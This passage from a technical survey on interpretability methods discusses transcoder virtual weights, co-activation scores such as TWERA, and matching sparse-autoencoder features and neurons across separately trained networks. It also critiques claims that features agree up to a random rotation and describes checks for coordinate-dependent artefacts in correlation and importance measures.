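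### A feature whose weights have misleading signs

One of the transcoder's features activates strongly only on newline tokens, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations in computer code, and weakly on some other whitespace tokens. Yet the newline token's direct weight is small, though positive, and whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which would suggest that the feature detects how far into a document a token is.

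That interpretation is wrong because position also reaches the feature through attention. Turner and colleagues compared the two position inputs across 271 passages and found that they nearly cancelled. Regressing one on the other gave a slope of −0.993 (r² = 0.912), so when one rose, the other fell by almost the same amount. Their sum was roughly constant and supplied at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature. Measuring only the direct path would therefore show a strong effect of position that nearly disappears when both paths are included.

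The signal that activates the feature comes from earlier tokens, through attention. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. Newlines activate the feature much more easily because the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, which raise the amount of attention input they need.

The negative weights are therefore real, and they were among the most effective and helpful weights into the feature. They help the feature distinguish a newline in code from other tokens that receive the same signal. They don't mean that the feature is unrelated to whitespace, or that whitespace always turns it off.

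### How many weights can one remove?

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model simple enough to understand. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was about 3.38 nats per token.

| Share removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
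| 70% | 99 million | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.0702 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level of pruning. A model with 85% of its virtual weights removed still has about 17 times as many weights as the original has parameters. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, which brings the model to roughly the size of the original, made its predictions much worse.

A better score might remove more weights, so Turner and colleagues directly estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average, 47.6% of them lowered the loss. Tens of per cent still remained when they counted only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero. Keeping every helpful weight in this single-layer model would therefore leave tens of millions to interpret.

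The estimate is lower if one can accept losing the least helpful weights. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Keeping 2.43% of the full set would leave about 8 million weights. But these figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. Finding which weights to keep would also require measuring helpfulness for all 331 million, which takes a lot of computation even for this model.

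### Weighting by co-activation

Large models need scores that take less compute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) computed virtual weights between the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each of these features can write to several later layers, so the decoder vector in the formula is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers before the target reads the stream. Many of the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no obvious relation to games.

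In a sample of 1,000 features from their 18-layer model, many pairs with extremely large positive weights were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such a weight never gets a chance to help activate its target on that text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. They used two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted form (TWERA):

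$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] V_{st}, \qquad V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average direct input from the source to the target over all tokens, counting tokens where the target is inactive as zero. TWERA gives more importance to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning.

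In this example, the target is active on 2% of tokens, always with an activation of 1:

| Source | Virtual weight | Average source activation while the target is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated feature | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Related feature | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Feature that is nearly always active | 0.01 | 60 | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Feature that switches the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

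Both scores correctly discard the unrelated feature. But they also rank a tiny weight first, because its source is very active, and give zero to a source that prevents the target from activating. Ameisen and colleagues noted both problems with TWERA, which gave large scores to many extremely small virtual weights and handled inhibition badly. Inhibition was essential for the newline feature. To account for inhibition, Turner and colleagues calculate a feature's activation with and without each weight that leads to it, even when the feature is inactive.

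For the game feature, TWERA kept the most interpretable connections, including one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, and filtered out many unrelated ones. But the result depends on the text used to measure co-activation, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider TWERA unreliable as a weight-based method.

TWERA can still be useful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested it on ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when suppressed, and a language model ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. Ranks ran from 0 (perfect) to 1, and random guessing would average 0.5. The right feature's average rank was 0.457 when the language model saw only texts that activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the features with the highest TWERA scores. This gain was modest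 and the test was small, but showing the tokens that each feature promotes instead of the TWERA features improved the rank only to 0.446.

### When the raw weights are right

Raw virtual weights sometimes need no correction. Turner and colleagues describe a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights lead to tokens such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are also helpful, and sorting or filtering by effectiveness hardly changes the list of top weights.

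Golimblevskaia and colleagues found both outcomes in one model, Gemma-2-2B. Two transcoder features, in layers 18 and 20, both activate on the word "all". For the layer 18 feature, the tokens with the largest direct weights include "All", "all" and "ALL". For the layer 20 feature, they are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it.

The very strong virtual weight from the layer 18 feature to the layer 20 feature explains part of the difference. When the model read "The team completed all", the word's embedding contributed 60.67 to the layer 18 feature, and the next largest source contributed 8.39. The layer 20 feature received 8.91 from the embedding and 8.03 from the layer 18 feature. A strong direct connection to a token may be easier to distinguish from interference than a weaker one that shares its role with another feature. An analyst can't determine which situation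 applies from the list of weights without running the model.

### A better basis instead of a better score

Turner and colleagues doubt that further refining the score would help much. Effectiveness gave rankings similar to those from a version of ERA, and pruning by effectiveness already leaves about as many weights as they estimate are helpful. They think the larger problem is that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for describing the computation.

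For example, a model might learn that tokens which end a word usually come before tokens which begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, describing this rule with single tokens takes a million weights, one for each pair. All of these weights are helpful, so no score could justify removing them. If the basis had one unit for "the word has ended", the same rule would need only 1,000 weights into that unit and 1,000 out of it.

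Turner and colleagues haven't yet found such a basis. They expect similar interference if the units are instead pieces of the weight matrices, like those in Goodfire's parameter decomposition, because those pieces also interact through the residual stream. They think effectiveness and helpfulness may be most useful for recognising a better basis once someone finds it, because most of its virtual weights would be ineffective or harmful and could be removed.

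## Matching neurons and features across separately trained networks

A virtual weight connects two units of the same network, so the analyst knows which vectors to multiply. Comparing two separately trained networks is harder because each training run produces its own neuron order and can also produce a differently rotated residual stream.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the features of two SAEs have no common order either, even if both SAEs come from the same network. The comparison determines what the analyst has to match:

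| Comparison | What needs matching |
|---|---|
| Neurons in two networks, by their activations | Order |
| Residual-stream vectors in two networks | Rotation |
| Features of two SAEs trained on one network | Order |
| Decoder vectors of SAEs trained on two networks | Order and rotation |

### Rules for pairing

Suppose that two SAEs trained on the same network have two features each, and that their decoder vectors have these cosines:

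| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Four common rules give different answers to how similar the dictionaries are:

| Rule | Pairs | Average cosine | Share of a's features matched above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for each a | a₁–b₁, a₂–b₁ | 0.875 | 100% |
| Mutual best match | a₁–b₁ | 0.90 | 50% |
| Greedy one-to-one | a₁–b₁, a₂–b₂ | 0.50 | 50% |
| Optimal one-to-one | a₁–b₂, a₂–b₁ | 0.825 | 100% |

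The best-match rule lets several features share a partner, and its average can depend on whether matching starts from a or b. The greedy rule takes the most similar pair, removes both features and repeats. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports best, mutual and greedy matches, and uses the mutual rule as its main measure because it is the strictest of the three. Apart from ties, every mutual best match is also a greedy match, because neither feature has a more similar partner that the greedy rule could pair it with first.

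The optimal rule finds the one-to-one pairing p that maximises the average similarity $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{i,p(i)}$. The Hungarian algorithm computes this pairing exactly, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match two SAEs with 131,000 features each.

Cosine similarities between decoder vectors are meaningful only when the vectors share a set of coordinates, so analysts often compare different networks by running the same text through both and pairing the features that activate on the same tokens. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares Pythia, a transformer language model, with Mamba, which has a different architecture. For each Pythia feature, it takes the highest Pearson correlation between that feature's activations and those of any Mamba feature over a million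 tokens. This measure doesn't depend on either network's coordinates, but it is easiest to use when both models split text into the same tokens.

#### When directions and activations disagree

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if both sparse autoencoders reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Two features can have the same decoder direction but activate on different inputs, which gives a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. It is also possible for features with perpendicular decoder directions to always activate together, which gives a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

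Both properties matter for a feature's effect. If the rest of the network is a fixed linear map J, the similarity of two features' effects on the output is

$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho_{\text{act}} \cdot \cos_G(d_1, d_2), \qquad G = J^{\top} J$$

The cosine uses the metric G, which measures directions by their effect on the output. If the cosine is 0.9 and the activation similarity is 0.5, the similarity between the effects is only 0.45.

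Suvorikova and colleagues define $\rho_{\text{act}}$ without subtracting the means, so it is a cosine similarity rather than a Pearson correlation. The difference is small for features that are rarely active. But two independent features that are always active, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a Pearson correlation of 0.

One-to-one pairing can also fail when one SAE splits a feature that the other keeps whole. Suppose a feature in the first SAE corresponds to four features in the second. All four write the same direction as the original feature, and each accounts for a quarter of its squared activation. Each part then has an activation similarity of √(1/4) = 0.5 with the whole, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject all four, although their combined output equals that of the original feature.

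Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which allows fractional pairings. Each feature has a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The method distributes that weight among features in the other dictionary to minimize the total dissimilarity between paired features, with each pair counted in proportion to the weight assigned to it. In the example, a quarter of the whole feature's weight goes to each part. The soft-matching score of Khosla and Williams works similarly but gives all units in a network equal weight.

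### How much the best match inflates a score

When one random vector in 512 dimensions is compared with 4,096 others, the best match typically has a cosine of about 0.16 by chance. Each cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, and the largest of 4,096 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean.

In 64 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.125, so the same calculation gives 0.45. The exact value is slightly lower because the normal approximation overestimates how often large cosines occur in so few dimensions.

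| Random vectors to choose from | Dimensions | Typical best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 0.37 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.43 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 0.16 |
| 32,768 | 768 | 0.15 |

The quality of chance matches depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of candidates. Trained vectors often concentrate in only some of the available dimensions, so they can match by chance considerably better than vectors spread evenly across the whole space.

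For correlations between activations, the inflation depends on how often the features are active. If two unrelated features have varied activations on a million independent tokens, their correlation has a standard deviation of 0.001, and the best of 24,576 candidates would reach only about 0.004. Chance correlations can be much larger between rare features. Suppose every feature is active on just 10 of the million tokens, always with the same strength. About 2.5 of the 24,576 candidates will then share a token with any given feature by chance, and sharing a single token gives a correlation of about 0.1.

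*SharedSAE* (2026), a paper on training one dictionary for several language models, excludes features that fire fewer than 10 times from its matched comparison. It pairs the features of separately trained SAEs by best match, with no one-to-one restriction. This inflates the match scores, so they give an upper bound on what any one-to-one pairing could achieve. If a shared dictionary beats this bound, a poor choice of pairing for the separate SAEs can't explain its advantage.

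### Fitting a rotation before comparing

To compare vectors from two residual streams directly, one first has to bring them into the same coordinates. Procrustes alignment does this with activations for the same text. If the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two networks' centred activations on the same tokens, it finds

$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O = I} \|A_2 O - A_1\|, \qquad A_2^{\top} A_1 = U S V^{\top} \;\Rightarrow\; R = U V^{\top}$$

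The text provides the pairs of activations, so there is no need to match features beforehand. R can then rotate the second network's decoder vectors, or any other writing vectors, into the first network's coordinates.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models trained separately on different languages. A search for the matching representation in the other model succeeded 0.2% of the time without a rotation and 88.7% of the time after a single Procrustes rotation. Less restricted maps brought the vectors closer together but produced fewer correct matches. For example, the mean squared error was 0.439 for an affine map and 0.689 for the rotation. An affine map can lower the error by stretching some directions more than others, but this distorts the angles between vectors.

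Even a rotation can overfit, since it has 130,816 free parameters in 512 dimensions. If there are no more pairs of vectors than dimensions, and the vectors on each side are perpendicular to one another, some rotation maps one set exactly onto the other even if the sets are unrelated. One should therefore fit R on some of the text and measure the similarity on the rest.

### Do wider networks learn the same neurons?

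If separately trained networks learned the same neurons in different orders, optimally pairing their neurons would give correlations close to 1. A popular argument that wide networks come close to this is based on merging, in which researchers reorder one network's neurons to match another's and then average their weights. When the networks are narrow, the merged network performs much worse than either original, but the gap shrinks as the networks get wider.

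Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether individual neurons match better in wider networks. They used ResNet20, a standard image classifier, and versions up to 32 times as wide, and measured the correlation between neurons under the best one-to-one pairing. The correlation stayed nearly constant as width increased, even though merging the networks worked increasingly well. A wider layer offers more candidates for each match, which should raise the correlation slightly by chance, so the real agreement may have fallen.

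Merging may still improve with width because wider networks seem to tolerate noise better, so the other network's weights do less harm. Brown and colleagues found that the merging penalty also shrank with width when they averaged the networks without reordering any neurons, and when they averaged a trained network with a random one. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) likewise reports that reordering helps narrow networks, but that at sufficiently large widths the penalty nearly disappears with or without it.

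Brown and colleagues also found that two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones, except at the narrowest widths. A high matching score can therefore arise without learning. One possible reason is that neurons with random weights respond mostly to broad properties of an image, so each neuron has many near matches in a large layer of the other network.

A real correspondence should also be consistent. If neuron 5 in network A matches neuron 12 in network C, and neuron 12 in C matches neuron 40 in network B, then matching A directly with B should pair neurons 5 and 40. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the direct and indirect pairings were not similar, even in wider networks. Many pairings can have almost the same total score, which could partly explain this.

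These findings are consistent with those of Khosla and Williams, whose matching score fell as they rotated one network's activations, because neurons can match better than random directions do without having one-to-one counterparts. Brown and colleagues also found that neuron axes matter within a network. When they randomly rotated a layer and retrained only the later ones, accuracy fell substantially. Performance therefore depends on having suitable axes, but these can differ between training runs.

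They also found that when they copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one and froze them, the remaining layers matched much better after training. This worked for a ConvNeXt image classifier and a vision transformer.

### Two SAEs trained on the same network

Two SAEs trained on the same network use the same coordinates, so a rotation can't explain differences between them. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random initialisation differed.

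Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and the two runs sometimes gave a feature different partners. The average cosine was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both runs and 0.33 for the others. They count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. According to EleutherAI's earlier blog post on the experiment, this threshold excludes more than 99% of the features with conflicting matches.

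By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The blog post gave 53% for the same kind of SAE, so the exact share is uncertain. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

The cosine threshold of 0.7 affects these numbers but doesn't fully explain the lack of agreement. The blog post also reports a count that includes every feature whose two matchings agreed, regardless of cosine. By that count, more than 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features still had no counterpart.

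The share of common features hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose paired each feature with its best match instead of using the Hungarian algorithm, because most features already had their nearest neighbour as a partner. The best match among this many random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so the inflation from choosing the best match can't produce many cosines above 0.7. It affects low scores more, but even the average of 0.33 for conflicting matches is well above 0.15, probably because trained feature vectors aren't spread evenly over all 768 dimensions.

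A feature with no counterpart in another SAE can still be interpretable. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its activations with 86.5% accuracy. Its partner in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

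The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are built and trained. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, and SAEs trained for longer shared more. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that the network itself lacks definite features.

Paulo and Belrose also found that a shared initialisation can make features look more universal than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this shared seed.

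### Pairing features of different models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) dealt separately with the order of features and the rotation of their space. They compared SAEs from models that share a tokenizer, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, or Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each feature in one SAE, they found the feature in the other with the most highly correlated activations. They then compared the decoder vectors of the paired features using measures that rotation doesn't affect.

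Representational similarity analysis, one of these measures, computes the distances between all the features within each model, then the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Another measure finds the linear combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the paired features. This second measure can be high even for unrelated data, and it reaches 1 if there are no more pairs than dimensions. Lan and colleagues therefore compared each score with the scores for random pairings of the same features. They report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models.

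The design selects pairs by their activations but scores them by their decoder vectors, so choosing the best match doesn't directly inflate the score. However, Lan and colleagues kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five most activating tokens, and removed features for punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, which raised the scores considerably. The results therefore describe the features that remained after this filtering, not whole dictionaries.

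A pairing can also beat random pairings even if its individual matches are wrong. Suppose both models have one tight cluster of features for months and another for countries. Pairing January with June and France with Peru would preserve the short distances within clusters and the long distances between them, while a random pairing would mix the clusters. Lan and colleagues partly address this by also shuffling pairs within groups of related features, such as those for emotions, which is a stricter test because the features have to match within the group.

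### Are features the same up to a random rotation?

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the stronger claim that separately trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine copies of Pythia-70m with different random seeds. McCann trained SAEs with 4,096 features on their 512-dimensional residual streams.

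McCann first compared decoder vectors in their original coordinates. In the intermediate layers, the average best cosine between two seeds was 0.91 to 0.93, which would usually suggest that the SAEs had learned the same features. But when McCann applied one seed's SAE to another seed's activations, it reconstructed them very badly. The measure was explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

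Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the mean. McCann then fitted one Procrustes rotation for each pair of seeds at each site in the network, and repeated the test. The ranges cover the averages at different sites:

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
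| Explained variance on another seed | −2.11 to +0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations between seeds | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

#### The decoder cosines don't fit a random rotation

If the second network's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, its features should be rotated copies too. A random rotation in 512 dimensions makes a vector nearly perpendicular to its original, so the best raw cosine similarity among 4,096 candidates should be about 0.16. McCann found values above 0.9, which chance could produce only if the vectors were confined to the same eight or nine dimensions.

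McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. This is hard to accept, because the decoder vectors have to add up to the activations. If the activations rotate and the decoder vectors don't, something other than the activations must largely determine where those vectors point.

A shared initialisation would explain this result, because decoders that started from the same random vectors and moved only slightly in training would still resemble one another, whatever the networks had learned. McCann trained the SAEs on only 65,536 tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. The SAEs had eight times as many features as dimensions, so they might reconstruct activations well without their decoder vectors moving far. Researchers do reuse seeds, as they did for Gemma Scope, but McCann doesn't say whether these SAEs shared one.

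The cause is therefore still unknown, but it should be easy to determine because McCann has released the code. If the SAEs share an initialisation, each feature's best match in the other SAE will usually be the feature with the same index, and each decoder vector will still be close to its starting value. Retraining with different seeds should then sharply lower the raw cosines. Recomputing the cosines after the rotation would also help, because features that are rotated copies of each other should then match better.

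#### Is the rotation random?

McCann's evidence for randomness starts with the distance between R and the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99. A random rotation would give about √(2 × 512) = 32. For any orthogonal matrix,

$$\|R - I\|^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R)$$

so this result means only that the diagonal entries of R add up to roughly zero. McCann also found that the eigenvalues of R had the distribution expected for a random rotation.

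A simple matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last to the front, would pass both tests, with a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann ruled out plain reorderings because the nearest one was only about 7% closer to R than the identity was. But eigenvalues don't depend on the basis, so the same shift in another basis could pass all three tests, and the results are consistent with a random rotation but don't establish that R is one.

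Procrustes alignment also determines R well only along directions where the two networks' activations vary together. If they vary along only 50 of 512 directions, noise determines how R treats the other 462, and that part of R will look random. The eigenvalue test weights every direction equally, whereas explained variance depends mostly on the few with high variance. At the first site McCann tested, before any transformer layer, the activations have extremely low rank, and the fitted rotation there also looked random.

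This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the method can detect shared coordinates when they exist. When McCann compared an early and a late checkpoint from one training run at layer 3, the distance was 16.81, which gives an average diagonal entry of 0.72 under the formula. One would also expect a random relationship between separate runs if nothing in training fixed the orientation of the stream. One could find out how much of R the data determine by fitting it on two separate samples of text and checking in which directions the results agree.

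In the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to examine the randomness claim in particular, and calls the checkpoint comparison the most doubtful part of the work because it covers only one layer of one model.

#### What the recovery demonstrates

The improvement in explained variance doesn't depend on the rotation being random. It shows that the SAE works on another seed's activations once they are in the right coordinates, but it is weak evidence that the two networks have the same features. In McCann's control, which used a small transformer trained to match brackets, an SAE reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations almost perfectly, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Noise has no learned features, so a rotation could probably restore reconstruction just by aligning the directions in which the activations vary most.

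McCann uses this control to show how badly the SAE fails on another seed. The post also proposes a test in which the theory would fail if a rotation didn't improve reconstruction between two large models. The control weakens this test, because a rotation could improve reconstruction even if the models' individual features differed.

Correlations between activations are a more direct test of individual features. In Pythia-70m they averaged 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation, far higher than before it, so some features seem to transfer. But if the site averages are typical, fewer than half the features at most of the sites had a correlation above 0.5, and McCann acknowledges that a rotation doesn't explain all of the difference.

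#### "Inverted" steering

McCann also tested how steering vectors transfer between seeds. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, all taken from one Pythia-70m seed, had 1.8 to 10 times as much effect on other seeds as on the original. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and in places describes it as a change of sign.

The Pythia measurements can't show a change of sign because they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities move and is never negative. A ratio of 10 shows that the vector disturbed the other model more, but not whether a vector for positive sentiment made the text more negative. In the bracket-matching model, one vector had no effect on its own seed at a low dose but reduced accuracy by 0.183 on the others, which isn't a change of sign.

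A random rotation would make the vector nearly perpendicular to the intended direction, so its effect should be unrelated to the intended one, not opposite to it. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before moving them between models. This follows from the theory, but the experiments used only unrotated vectors, and McCann lists the benefit as a prediction.

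## Testing whether a measured correlation is an artefact

A correlation between weight vectors can be real and still not support the conclusion that an analyst draws from it. It may come from the choice of coordinates, from a direction that every vector in the layer shares, or from the architecture. Five checks help to tell these explanations apart:

1. State the claim and the invariant quantity that it should rest on.
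2. Apply a function-preserving transformation, confirm that the outputs stay the same, and recompute the measure.
3. Shuffle the pairs.
4. Repeat the measurement on untrained weights.
5. Compare the result with an ablation, which removes part of the network and measures how the outputs change.

### State the claim

"The weights are correlated" is too vague to test. A more specific claim determines what to measure and which transformations must leave the measure unchanged. In this table, the gains and centring are already folded into the weights.

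| Claim | Quantity | Transformations it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron reinforces what it reads | Sign of the dot product of its reading and writing vectors | Any change of basis |
| Two ungated neurons write similar directions | Cosine between their writing vectors | Rotations of the residual stream |
| Two ungated neurons promote the same tokens | Correlation between their vocabulary scores | Any change of basis, and adding a constant to every logit |
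| Two networks learned the same neurons | Correlation between matched neurons' activations | Reordering the neurons of either network |
| One attention head matters more than another | Change in the output after removing each head | Rescaling the matrices inside a head |

Choosing the layers and thresholds in advance also helps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Testing 20 independent layers at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even when no layer has an effect.

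### Transform the network without changing its outputs

The next step is to rewrite the network in different coordinates and run both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the transformation is wrong and the test is invalid. If the outputs agree but the measure changes, the measure depends on the coordinates.

Passing this test is only informative if the transformation could have changed the measure, which a rotation can't do to a cosine.

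Cain ran the test on two small image classifiers, using the cosines between their hidden activations for different images. Cain multiplied the activations by an invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights by D⁻¹, so that the two matrices cancelled. Every prediction stayed the same, and the logits changed by only about 0.00001.

| Dataset and network | Mean absolute change in cosine | Jaccard overlap of the ten nearest neighbours |
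|---|---|---|
| Digits, two-layer network | 0.133 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.050 | 0.72 |

In the second result, the transformation replaced about 1.6 of every ten neighbours, so Cain overstates the change by describing it as about 28%. The Jaccard overlap is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 neighbours, since 8.4/11.6 = 0.72.

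Cain also varied the condition number of D, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which D stretches a vector. With a condition number of 1, the cosines didn't change. With a condition number of 20, the average change on CIFAR-10 was 0.08, and 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour.

The models in these experiments were small, and Cain transformed only one layer in each. Training might never produce such distortions, and normalisation would rule them out in a transformer's residual stream. The experiments show how much cosines can change while the network's function stays the same, but not how often published cosines are misleading.

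A condition number of 20 isn't extreme compared with some ordinary analysis choices, though. In the Digits network, the variance of the activations ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 across their principal directions, so whitening them has a condition number of √(36.6/0.015), or about 49.

### Add a constant to the activations

Some function-preserving transformations shift activations instead of scaling them. If a neuron's activation feeds into a linear layer, one can add 1 to that activation for every input and adjust the linear layer's biases to compensate. Oikarinen and colleagues used this shift to test measures of how well a text description matches a neuron.

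Suppose a neuron has activations (0, 0, 0, 1) on four images. One description fits only the last image, and a more general one fits the first, second and last.

| Description | Cosine before | Cosine after adding 1 | Pearson before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| General: (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

After the shift, cosine similarity prefers the wrong description. Pearson correlation doesn't change because it subtracts the mean activation first.

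Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on a bird classifier with neurons that represent known concepts. They scored each measure by how reliably it ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Adding 1 to every activation lowered the score for cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04, while Pearson correlation stayed at 0.89. (The text of the paper gives 0.99 and 0.01 for cosine similarity, which doesn't match its table, but the collapse is just as clear.)

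Two other sanity checks change a concept's labels. One removes half of them at random, and the other adds an equal number of false labels. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five of the 18 tested did: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding false labels never lowered recall, which here means the share of strongly activating inputs that have the label. Cosine similarity passed both checks but failed when the activations shifted, so passing a few sanity checks doesn't make a measure safe in general.

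A measure should ignore the constant in these activations because it has no effect on the network's function. A writing vector's mean coordinate is irrelevant to the function only in LayerNorm models, so the result doesn't mean that Pearson correlation is better for weight vectors.

### Check importance scores for arbitrary scales

Other measures besides correlations also depend on coordinates. Researchers often rank attention heads by the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, treating heads with larger gradients as more important. Kim tested whether these rankings stay the same under function-preserving transformations.

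Multiplying a head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c, which leaves the attention scores unchanged, divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. In this example, the score is the combined length of the two gradients:

| Head | Length of query gradient | Length of key gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.24 |
| B, as stored | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| B, with c = 1/3 | 6 | 0.67 | 6.04 |

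Head B now ranks above head A, although it does exactly what it did before. Kim proved that suitable scales can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as no gradient is zero.

Kim ran 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling the heads in one layer each time. In the median test, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. The average gradient length grew by a factor of 2.0 to 3.5. Some private training methods shrink an example's gradient if its length exceeds a threshold, and in the median test the gradients of 20.8% of examples crossed that threshold.

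These changes can greatly affect pruning, which removes the heads that seem least important. In the most extreme case, Kim removed 22 heads from a sentiment classifier called ELECTRA, once using the ranking from before rescaling and once using the ranking from after. The two sets of removed heads differed by only four, but the first pruned model had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to guessing, and the second had 94.84%.

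In one test on RoBERTa, another text classifier, scales between just 0.5 and 2 changed a pruned model's accuracy by 17.89 percentage points. The public checkpoints that Kim examined were much closer to balanced than this range, although Kim regards it as comparable to the imbalance in ordinary checkpoints. The tests are therefore better evidence about models that a compression tool has rescaled than about typical downloaded models.

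Kim proposes several remedies:

- **Ablation.** Remove each head and measure the effect on the output. This is the most direct option, but it requires running the model once for every head.
- **Path normalisation.** Multiply the length of each gradient by the length of the corresponding weights. Rescaling changes the two lengths by opposite factors, which cancel.
- **Balancing.** Rescale each pair of matrices to have equal lengths before computing gradients.
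- **A score for the whole product.** For low-rank updates such as LoRA, compute the gradient with respect to the product BA. This score survives any invertible change of basis, but it can't rank individual columns.

Ablation, path normalisation and balancing each gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. Kim acknowledges that this consistency doesn't guarantee a good choice of heads, because a method can choose the same set in both versions of a model even if removing that set harms accuracy.

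Kim recommends testing several ranges of scales and comparing the decisions as well as the scores. If the decision changes only with extreme scales, one can choose an explicit convention for the coordinates and report it. If it changes even with mild scales, one should balance the weights first or use a different measure.

### Shuffle the pairs

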